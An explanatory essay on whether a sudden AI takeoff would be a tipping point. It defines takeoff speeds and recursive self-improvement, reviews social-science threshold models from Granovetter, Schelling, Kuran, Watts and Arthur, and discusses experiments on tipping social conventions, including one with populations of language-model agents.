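# Sudden AI takeoff as a tipping point: the conditions and the criticisms

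## What do "takeoff" and "tipping point" mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world grow to match. A *tipping point*, in social science and in the study of climate and ecosystems, is a threshold at which a small change sets off a large, self-reinforcing change in the state of a system. Some people expect takeoff to be sudden, with little seeming to change until AI passes a certain level of ability, after which each improvement brings the next one sooner. This resembles a tipping point, but whether it is one depends a good deal on how both terms are defined.

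### Takeoff

The argument behind the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, and later writers usually date it to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

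Good left it implicit that the process repeats, with one AI system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this *recursive self-improvement*, now the standard name for AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems. He uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion.

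*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) arranges the older terms in a causal chain: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and a *singularity* is the hypothetical end state. AISafety.info, an introductory site, notes, however, that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers have largely dropped it. "Intelligence explosion" is still in use. Twenty-two researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, used it in the title of a September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues). The term loosely means any very rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research, but some economists reserve it for growth that would pass every finite level by a fixed date. "Takeoff" has also spread beyond specialists.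 *Will AI kill us all* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, treats this scale as common usage. Even a very fast takeoff can happen without a *discontinuity*, which is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous.

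*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* contrasts the roughly continuous progress of guns with the discontinuous progress of powered flight. Guns improved through many separate inventions, from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle. Several of these appeared quite abruptly, but overall progress looked roughly continuous, even when it sped up during the industrial revolution. In powered flight, few people were working on the problem, there was little besides gliders between not flying and flying, and the Wright brothers made several breakthroughs in a short time. The essay also allows for a discontinuity in the rate of progress, where the rate changes suddenly even if the level of technology does not.

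An intelligence explosion and a discontinuity can each happen without the other, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* models them separately. AI might jump to human level once one missing component is added, and then improve slowly. Or it might reach human level on trend and accelerate afterwards.

AI's abilities and its effects on the world may also change at different speeds. *Capability takeoff* is the rise in AI's abilities. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. Three years would be only "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, but Davidson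 starts measuring well before human-level AI, which is Bostrom's starting point. Davidson's best guess for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence was less than a year.

*Impact takeoff* is the rise in AI's effects on the economy and society. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* describes how it can lag behind capability or outpace it. Regulation, safety concerns or scarce equipment could keep advanced AI out of most of the economy for decades. But if firms adopt more capable systems with less delay than they adopted weaker ones, the effects could arrive suddenly even after capability has risen gradually. Economic statistics are therefore a poor guide to capability. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed.

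In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a widely quoted test based on world output. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Suppose the world economy grows at 3 per cent a year, close to its recent rate, and then doubles in twelve months. This takeoff is fast, because output grew only about 13 per cent in the four years before the doubling. If growth had first risen to 20 per cent a year and stayed there for four years, output would have doubled in that time, and the takeoff would count as slow even if output then doubled again in twelve months.

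"Slow" is an odd word for growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is the rate a four-year doubling implies. The test is only whether a period of very fast growth comes before a period of extremely fast growth, and it sets no date for either. In lectures from November 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expected AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two.

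Davidson expresses the test as a ratio between successive doubling times, and calls a ratio of four or more fast and two or less slow. In the historical record in the *Takeoff speeds report*, each of the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 took between a half and a third as long as the one before it. Every doubling since 1913 has taken more than half as long as the one before, and the latest, which ended in 2019, took 19 years. A ratio above four is plausible only for the period around the agricultural revolution, where the data are very thin.

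### Tipping point

"Tipping point" at first literally meant the point at which something falls over. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* cites a literal use from an 1894 newspaper report of strikers heaving up a car, and a figurative one from 1905 about a governor supposedly close to getting drunk with power.

"Tipping point" became a term of social science through work on race and housing in American cities. Morton Grodzins's *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957) described white residents who would tolerate a few Black neighbours but began to leave once the Black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a critical level. He called that level the "tip point" and observed that it varied between cities and between neighbourhoods. Property dealers already talked among themselves of "tipping a building", which brought them higher revenues from overcrowded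 homes. Grodzins also noted that the process rarely stopped or reversed. He reported that the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan had found no mixed neighbourhood in Chicago where the shift from white to Black occupancy halted between 1940 and 1950. By 1959 journalists and law reviews were using the phrase "tipping point".

The economist Thomas Schelling formally modelled tipping points in 1971. In his model, a neighbourhood can settle as almost entirely white or almost entirely non-white, and crossing the tipping point between these two states starts a chain reaction. The neighbourhood can end up far more segregated than the average white resident wanted, according to VoxEU's *The Tipping Point*.

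Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) then popularised the phrase outside academia, applying it to ideas, products and habits that spread like viruses. Making Science Public's *Tipping point* (2022), a short history of the term, finds that researchers seldom used it before about 2000. Climate scientists took it up around 2004 and 2005. They had long discussed abrupt and irreversible shifts using technical terms such as "nonlinearity" and "hysteresis", and the new label brought the subject to public attention. By 2022 the phrase had appeared in the main decision text of a United Nations climate conference.

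In ordinary English, a tipping point is any small change that finally causes a big one. Scientific definitions are narrower and differ from one another. Timothy Lenton and colleagues, writing about the climate in 2008, defined a tipping point as a critical threshold at which a tiny disturbance can qualitatively alter a system's state or development. Egbert van Nes and colleagues, who work on ecosystems, suggested in 2016 that the term should apply wherever a positive feedback drives accelerating change into a new state. In 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues described conditions beyond which change perpetuates itself and may be irreversible.

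Richard Alley, who studied Greenland's ice cores, illustrates a tipping point with a canoe. You can lean a little, then a little more, without much happening, but leaning slightly further tips you into the water.

- **Reinforcing feedback** is a loop in which an increase in something causes a further increase in it. Past a certain angle, the canoe's tilt throws more weight to the low side, which tilts it further.
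- The **threshold** is that angle. Short of it the canoe rights itself.
- The **change of state** is from upright to capsized. Both conditions last if nobody interferes.
- **Hysteresis** means that undoing the trigger does not undo the change. Sitting up straight no longer helps once the canoe is upside down.

Definitions of "tipping point" differ most on hysteresis. McKay and colleagues say only that the change "may" be irreversible, and Lenton's wording leaves open whether it is.

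### Four ways to be sudden

People call at least four different patterns sudden. The numbers below are invented; each row follows some quantity over nine years.

| Pattern | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| Exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| S-curve | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
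| Move between two stable states | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 88 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The one-off jump is the simplest kind of discontinuity. An event in year 5, perhaps the discovery of a better method, raises the quantity far above its trend. The quantity then goes back to growing by two points a year, because the jump does not speed up later growth.

Exponential growth feeds on itself, since the existing amount produces the increase, but it has no threshold. The amount doubles in year 8 just as it does in year 1, and the later years feel different only because the steps are larger. Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the multiplier rose each year, from two to three to four to five, the sequence would begin 1, 2, 6, 24, 120. Ord shows that some curves of this kind would mathematically reach infinity by a fixed date while others never would, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects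 a real infinity.

An S-curve looks like an exponential at the start, and Ord warns that many apparent exponentials turn out to be the lower half of an S-curve. Here the ceiling is 100, and the quantity rises from 12 to 88 in the four middle years. The spread of a new product often looks like this. Under van Nes's broad wording, some S-curves would count as tipping points, because a feedback carries the system to a new state. But in a simple S-curve, the quantity grows from any small start, without having to cross a threshold first.

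The move between two stable states needs one more piece of information, which is what happens to the conditions around it. Take a lake that turns murky as fertiliser washes in (van Nes and colleagues mention nutrients flowing into a lake as a typical case). Let the pressure from fertiliser start at zero and rise by one unit a year, and let the last row of the table measure how murky the water is. For five years the lake hardly responds. At a pressure of 5 it flips. Now let the pressure fall again:

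| Fertiliser pressure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murkiness while pressure rises | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 88 | 90 |
| Murkiness while pressure falls | 10 | 10 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 88 | 90 |

The pressure has to drop all the way to 1 before the water clears, so going back from 5 to 4 is not enough. At a pressure of 3, the lake can be at 12 or at 86, depending on its past.

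Only this last pattern is a tipping point in the strict sense. A tipping point is not necessarily the fastest change, since the exponential row adds 128 points in its final year, more than the lake moves in the whole period. The jump and the lake both change sharply in year 5 after years of little change, so someone who saw only those two rows could not tell which change would persist if its cause went away. They would have to know the mechanism or try reversing the cause.

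### What might change suddenly

Sudden change could occur in AI research, in the use of AI, or in the political or public response to it. In research, AI systems could begin to improve faster, possibly because AI helps write the code and run the experiments for its successors. In use, firms, governments and ordinary people could adopt AI quickly, some of them perhaps mainly because others already have. The response includes laws, protests, votes, and views on what is acceptable to build. Capability takeoff concerns AI research. Impact takeoff depends heavily on use and politics, and either could shift abruptly in a year when AI systems improved no faster than before.

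## How do social scientists model a tipping point?

The best-known models of social tipping points assume that each person decides whether to act partly by looking at how many others are acting. A person's *individual threshold* is the share of others who must act before that person will. If we know everyone's threshold, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how far the action will spread. A slight change in the thresholds can greatly change the result.

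### Granovetter's riot

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the idea its standard form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

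If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else will join a riot of one, so it ends there. This change raises the average threshold by 0.01. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the crowds differ by a single person.

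In this model, a person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining a riot begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. One drawback, the risk of arrest, falls as the riot grows. The threshold may not match what the person thinks is right.

The general rule is short. To find how many people will be rioting at the next step, count everyone whose threshold the present riot has met. If 60 per cent are rioting now, the next share is the share of people with thresholds of 60 per cent or less. In symbols,

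r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

where r(t) is the share rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower. The riot stops changing when F(r) = r. Call any such value a resting point.

Resting points can be stable or unstable, depending on the slope of F, which is the number of people who join at the next step for each extra person rioting now. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The rule then has three resting points, at about 0.8, 14.4 and 100 rioters. The lowest is stable because the slope there is about 0.2, so a disturbance of one person shrinks to 0.2 and then to 0.04. The middle one is unstable because the slope there is about 2.3, so a disturbance of one person grows to more than two and then to more than five.

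The slope of F at an unstable resting point must exceed 1. On a graph of F against the current share, a 45-degree line marks where the next share would equal the current one. The curve starts above this line because a few people will riot even if nobody else does. It crosses below the line at the lowest resting point, where it must be flatter than the line. To cross back above the line at the unstable resting point, it must climb faster than the line, which has a slope of 1.

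The unstable point therefore separates riots that shrink from riots that grow. If 14 people start the riot, too few people have thresholds low enough to keep it at that size, and it shrinks to about one person, assuming that people can leave as well as join. If 15 start it, the riot grows to 16, 18, 24, 48 and 99 people, and then to everyone. Researchers call this point a *critical mass*, the share of adopters beyond which adoption continues without outside help, and experimenters have since looked for it in real groups.

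Granovetter then kept the mean at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The table applies his rule to one crowd on each side of that value, starting with nobody rioting and rounding to whole people.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
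|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation 13 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 23 | 45 | 94 | 100 |

When the thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, the stable resting point is at about 4 rioters and the unstable one at about 9. As the spread widens, the two points move together until they merge at about 6 and disappear, and the riot then grows to 100 without stopping. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological explanation for this jump, which comes from the way the individual thresholds combine.

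In the lower row, growth slows over the first four steps, and an observer at step 4 could reasonably conclude that the riot was petering out. The row also shows hysteresis. Once all 100 have joined, narrowing the spread from 13 back to 12 does not end the riot, because 100 is a resting point at that spread too.

Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and drew random crowds of 100 from it. In about half of these crowds, at most one person riots. Nobody riots if the crowd has no one with a threshold of 0, and only one person riots if it has one such person but no one with a threshold of 1 per cent. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have quite different histories of rioting.

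### Neighbourhoods and hidden opinions

Granovetter adapted his thresholds from Schelling's neighbourhood models of 1971 and 1972, in which white households differ in how large a minority share they will accept. According to The New Republic's *Situationism*, the whites with the lowest thresholds leave early and minority households replace them, which raises the minority share and drives out whites who were slightly more tolerant.

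A street can tip at a minority share well below the one its average household would accept. In a hypothetical example, a street starts with 100 white households, each of which wants to leave once the minority share passes its limit. The limits are spread evenly from 5 to 45 per cent, the least tolerant households leave first, and a minority household buys every vacant home. At a minority share of 8 per cent, seven or eight of the original households would want to leave, but eight already have, so the process stops. At 9 per cent, ten want to leave and only nine have. The tenth sale raises the share to 10 per cent, at which twelve or thirteen want to leave, and within a few more rounds no white household remains. The tipping point is just above 8 per cent, although the average household would have accepted 25 per cent.

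Schelling saw the same structure in many everyday settings. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists jaywalking, applause, bank runs, attendance at faculty seminars and pick-up volleyball games among his examples. He looked mainly for equilibria, and his chief finding was that there can be several. The same people, with the same preferences, could therefore end up with either a well-attended seminar or one that nobody attends.

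The economist Timur Kuran studied a case where people hide what they want, unlike in a neighbourhood, where anyone can at least see who has moved. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Two considerations shape the public preference. Supporting the stronger side brings rewards and safety, which increase with that side's apparent size. But pretending compromises a person's integrity, and does so more the further their public preference is from their private one.

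This trade-off gives each person a threshold, the share of visible opposition at which they will oppose the government publicly. Kuran leaves the functions general, but as an invented example, suppose reputation is worth one point times the share of people who publicly take your side, and full honesty is worth half a point. Someone who wholly opposes the government in private will then switch at 25 per cent, someone exactly undecided at 50 per cent, and a sincere supporter at 75 per cent. Most people in a country could detest their rulers while each waits for the others, so the government looks secure until some minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger.

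Kuran supports this with evidence that revolutions surprised the people with most at stake. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that people his age would die before the revolution in Russia came. Both revolutions looked inevitable afterwards, because people no longer had a reason to hide their grievances and historians could find plenty of evidence of discontent.

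This record fits the theory, but it does not measure anyone's threshold, and a revolution might also surprise people for other reasons. Hidden preferences are hard to observe in advance. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), Lustick and Miodownik tested Kuran's model on simulated populations.

### Networks that carry a cascade

In the simplest version of Granovetter's model, everyone in the square responds equally to everyone else. He also tried giving friends extra weight. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent who sees 48 of 100 people rioting would normally stay out. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of them rioters, and each friend counts double, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and this person joins. Friendships can also keep a riot from spreading. When Granovetter and his co-workers added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most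 common result in most of their simulations was a single rioter instead of 100.

Duncan Watts, another sociologist, asked how the number of connections between people affects the spread of a change. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), he linked people at random and let each respond only to their "neighbours", the people whose choices they pay attention to. He started with one adopter. Almost everyone the adopter can reach has only one neighbour who has adopted, so at first the change can spread only through people who need just one adopting neighbour to convince them.

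Suppose everyone's threshold is 18 per cent. A person with five neighbours adopts as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20 per cent, but a person with six needs two, since one in six is only about 17 per cent. Watts calls people who adopt after a single neighbour does "vulnerable", and a large cascade needs a connected cluster of them that reaches across the network.

This requirement can fail if people have too few neighbours or too many. If they average less than about one, the network breaks into fragments and the change cannot spread beyond the fragment where it began. If they average more than about six, most people have so many neighbours who have not switched that one adopter is not enough to persuade them. Between these limits, a single adopter can set off a cascade. Once the vulnerable cluster has switched, the more stubborn people next to it each have several neighbours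 who have adopted, and they usually switch as well. The upper limit applies to a very small starting group, and a larger group can set off a cascade in a denser network.

Large cascades are hardest to predict near the upper limit. Watts ran 1,000 trials on a simulated network of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 neighbours each. One trial produced a large cascade, which covered the whole network, and nothing about the initial shock distinguished it beforehand from the others. Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, and a highly connected person is much more likely than an average person to start a large cascade.

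Cascades occurred over a wider range of conditions when people's thresholds varied, but over a narrower range when their number of neighbours varied. This is because people with few neighbours are easy to convince but have few people to pass the change on to. Watts acknowledged that random networks only roughly approximate real ones, and that he lacked the data to tell which of his two patterns real cascades follow.

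### Arthur's competing technologies

A technology has *increasing returns* when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track gauges, because a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. In a well-known 1989 article, the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how increasing returns can lock a market into one technology. The first version of the article was a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

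Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a natural preference is worth ten points, and each earlier sale of a technology adds one point to its value. At first everyone buys what they like, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But if A ever leads by 11 sales, even a buyer who prefers B does better with A. From then on every buyer chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. With these numbers, one technology or the other takes over after 121 sales on average, and nobody can predict at the start which one it will be.

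The winner may not be the better technology in the long run, because early luck decides the outcome before the technologies show their later potential. Arthur calls this result *lock-in*. It also costs more to reverse the longer it lasts. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of just over one point wins back the buyers who prefer B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 90 points. If a technology's value did not depend on its earlier sales, buyers arriving at random would leave the two with roughly equal shares.

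### Direct and contextual tips

These models contain two kinds of trigger, which P. J. Lamberson and Scott Page distinguish in *Tipping Points* (2012). The paper formally defines a tipping point as a discontinuity between a system's current and future states. In a *direct tip*, a gradual change in a variable later produces a large jump in that same variable. In a *contextual tip*, a gradual change in one variable, often a background condition, produces a jump in a different one.

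Granovetter's crowd can tip in both ways. When the standard deviation of its thresholds is 10, starting with 15 rioters instead of 14 is a direct tip, because a small change in the number of rioters leads to a much larger one. Raising the standard deviation from 12 to 13 is a contextual tip. The number of initial rioters is the same, but a riot in this crowd can no longer stay small. Lamberson and Page observe that scholars and writers often concentrate on direct tips, which draws attention to the last person to join even though the change that mattered may have been in the makeup of the crowd.

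They also propose measuring a tip by how much it changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If two competing technologies are equally likely to win, the uncertainty is one *bit*, information theory's unit for the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. When one technology locks in, the uncertainty falls to zero. By this measure, a market can tip on a day when sales look ordinary, long before one product visibly dominates.

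By this standard, the steep part of an ordinary diffusion curve is not a tip, because no level of adoption separates success from failure. The S-curve in the previous section's table, which went 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, is steepest around 50 per cent only because users recruit non-users and there are many of both at that point. If a campaign raised the share in the third year from 12 to 15 per cent, the rest of the curve would come about three months earlier, but the final share would be the same.

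An epidemic can have an equally smooth curve and still contain a contextual tip. Its *reproduction number* is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose 100 infected travellers arrive in a city of a million. At a reproduction number of 0.9, they infect 90 people, who infect 81, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases. At 1.1, they infect 110, who infect 121, and in the standard model the epidemic eventually infects about 176,000 people. A small change in context, such as colder weather keeping people indoors, can raise the reproduction number from below 1 to above it.

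Infections can sustain their own growth only when the reproduction number is above 1. The final size of the epidemic rises steeply above that point, but it starts from almost nothing, with about 2 per cent of the population infected at a reproduction number of 1.01, 18 per cent at 1.1 and 58 per cent at 1.5. There need be no hysteresis either, since new infections dwindle if the number is pushed back below 1. The murky lake, by contrast, jumped to a new state and stayed there after the pressure eased. The reproduction number and the slope of Granovetter's curve both measure how many further cases one extra case produces, so 1 has the same meaning for each. Some models of AI research use a ratio of this kind.

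### What the models require

For all their differences, the models produce a tip only under broadly similar conditions.

1. People's choices must depend on one another. If nearly everyone's threshold is 0 or 100 per cent, Granovetter says, the threshold model is in effect falsified. He borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which many people on a street open their umbrellas at the start of a shower. The change is sudden, but each person is reacting to the rain.

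2. Thresholds must be bunched closely enough that, over some range, each extra participant brings in more than one other. A small overall spread does not guarantee a tip. In Granovetter's bell-shaped example, the riot took off when the spread *widened*, because the crowd then had enough early joiners to reach the bulk of people with thresholds near 25. But if the standard deviation exceeds about 40, the slope of the curve is below 1 everywhere. More than a quarter of the crowd riots unprompted, only one resting point remains, and it shifts gradually as the crowd changes. In Arthur's market, the corresponding requirement is that the value added by earlier sales can outgrow differences in taste.

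3. Connections must carry influence from one person to the next. Too few links confine a change, and in Watts's model too many can smother it. People also have to notice what others have done. Granovetter describes villages where women who adopt birth control keep it secret, so that enough of them may have adopted to persuade others without the others ever finding out.

4. Damping must be weak. Damping is any force that pushes back harder as participation rises. Some cautious people might join a riot when half the crowd has done so and leave when it reaches 90 per cent, for fear of reprisals. Diners avoid an empty restaurant but also one with a long wait. If a technology became less valuable with each sale, Arthur's market would settle into stable shares instead of locking in. Damping may also arrive only after a change has taken off. An epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.5 leaves about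 four people in ten uninfected, because immunity builds up until each case infects fewer than one other person.

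## Do groups, neighbourhoods and markets tip in practice?

Outside a laboratory, researchers can't see people's thresholds or rerun a social change with a slightly smaller push, so much of the clearest evidence for tipping points comes from small groups playing simple games for money. Census records and sales figures cover millions of people, but it is harder to tell from them what caused a change.

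### Overturning a name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid strangers to agree on a name for a face. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30 members, some of whom were secretly working for the experimenters. In each round, the software paired players at random, showed everyone the same photograph and asked for a name. Each player earned ten cents if the pair's answers matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

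The confederates then all began entering a different name and kept using it. In five groups they made up 21 per cent of the members or less, and they failed each time, with only 6 per cent of the other players on average using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and each time they won over at least 72 per cent of the other players. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

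A quarter of the group can be enough even though a player does best by using whatever name most partners use. In the computer model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the game, each player remembers roughly the last 12 names they met and picks the most common. This rule correctly predicted 80 per cent of the real players' choices. If 20 per cent of the group is committed to the new name, it will only occasionally be the most common of an ordinary player's last 12. In a simplified calculation that settles ties by coin toss, between 1 and 2 per cent of ordinary players use the new name at any time, and they go back to the old name about as fast as others leave it. With 25 per cent committed, ordinary players switch more often, and each one who switches, even temporarily, makes others more likely to do the same. Use of the new name rises slowly past 30 per cent of the group and then grows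 quickly. In a large simulated population, the threshold is 24.2 per cent committed.

That figure depends on the assumptions. In the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), the critical share is a little over 10 per cent if players remember four names, and 40 per cent if they remember 100. It falls below 10 per cent if the new name pays twice as much as the old one. The threshold is also sharp only in the long run. After 45 rounds, the average length of the real games, simulated minorities of 25 to 30 per cent had not always replaced the old name.

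The experiment included only ten groups, and none had a minority between 21 and 25 per cent. The players also had no reason to care which name won, whereas people are often attached to their customs. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value. The fraction needed to win also depends on how stubborn the minority is. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, simulated a similar game and found that this fraction changed when committed players could lose or gain commitment.

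### Groups that do not tip

A group can keep a norm that its members no longer like. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports a large laboratory experiment on this. The participants' preferences gradually moved away from the established choice, but anyone who switched before the others was penalised for not matching them.

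Simple algebra shows how such payoffs create a threshold. Suppose you meet one other person at random. Switching earns you a bonus b whomever you meet, and a mismatch costs you c. If a share p of the others have switched, switching is worth b − c(1 − p) to you and staying is worth −cp. Switching is therefore better once

p > (c − b) / 2c.

In an invented example, a mismatch with someone else loses you 10 points and switching earns you a bonus of 2, so you do better to wait until 40 per cent of the others have switched. Raising the bonus to 6 lowers that threshold to 20 per cent. If the loss from a mismatch then doubles to 20 points, the threshold rises to 35 per cent. Incentives can therefore move a tipping point a long way even if nobody's character changes.

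In experiments, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a harmful norm in 96 per cent of cases. This strongly supports the theory, although it helped that the experimenters had set the payoffs and so could calculate the thresholds. Many groups kept the harmful norm because their members wanted to avoid the costs of changing. This happened even when participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Groups did better when something helped their members reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

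Outside the laboratory, an observer may not know that a group is in this position. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, points out that it is hard to tell whether a norm reflects what people now want or has outlived the attitudes behind it.

Differences between people can also stop a change from spreading. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) examine this in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, with female genital cutting as their motivating example. They advise against starting a campaign to end a tradition by targeting the people most open to persuasion.

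An example with thresholds shows why. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, 40 will abandon a tradition once 30 per cent of the village has, another 30 will do so at 60 per cent, and the last 30 at 90 per cent. A campaign has the money to persuade 30 people. If it picks them from the most willing group, the other ten willing people follow, and the change stops at 40. If it persuades the 30 most resistant people, all 40 willing villagers follow, which brings the total to 70, and then the middle group joins too. The first campaign largely wasted its effort, because the willing people would have changed anyway once others had. Resistant people may cost more to persuade, however, or refuse altogether.

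This arithmetic also assumes that everyone in the village watches everyone else. If people pay attention only to their own side, converts on the other side do not count towards their threshold. The University of Lausanne's *Changing behavior*, a summary of the same research, adds that outsiders find it particularly difficult to persuade people, and that a population may not change even when its members seem individually open to change.

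Sönke Ehret and colleagues tested the effect of identity directly in an experiment around the 2020 American elections. Participants earned money by coordinating on one of two choices. After a norm had formed, the experimenters changed the incentives to favour the other choice. Groups moved quickly to the new norm when the choices had neutral labels. When the labels were partisan images, the groups got stuck in disagreement that cost them money, even though the financial incentive to switch was the same.

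People may also be slow to change. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (2021) reports another game with committed minorities, which recruited 180 people and used groups of 12 players. Computer bots acted as the committed minority, and other bots replaced the 32 recruits who did not complete the instructions. In the resulting model, inertia can delay a change for a long time, while people's preference for rising trends makes the change explosive once it begins. A long period without change is therefore poor evidence that a group is far from its tipping point, or that it has one.

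### Language models playing the same game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the human players with AI agents, all copies of one language model. In each round, two agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt included its last few results but did not mention the larger population. Groups of 24 agents reliably agreed on a letter without central coordination.

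The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. Given the letters Q and M, a fresh copy of Llama 3.1, one of Meta's models, chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But after two rounds, its response to a record containing both letters depended on the order in which they had appeared, and this made it more likely to choose M. All 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents ended up using M.

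Ashery and colleagues then started with groups whose members all agreed on one letter and added committed agents, who always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | To replace M, the favoured letter | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
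| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Only Claude came close to the human result. Groups of Llama 2 agents gave up M only when two-thirds of the agents were committed to the alternative. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents gave up Q without any outside pressure, so for them Q was not a stable state that could be tipped. An engineer who measured the critical mass for one model could therefore be badly wrong about how easily agents running its successor would change their behaviour. The direction of the change matters almost as much. With Llama 3, overturning M took six times as many committed agents as overturning Q.

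These values are rough. Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times, except with Llama 3, where they ran it only three times. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory and played in larger groups. Their low thresholds may partly reflect the shorter memory, which also lowers the critical share in the model of Centola and colleagues. The four language models date from 2023 and 2024, and each group contained copies of only one of them. Groups that mix models, or in which each agent interacts with only some of the others, might behave differently.

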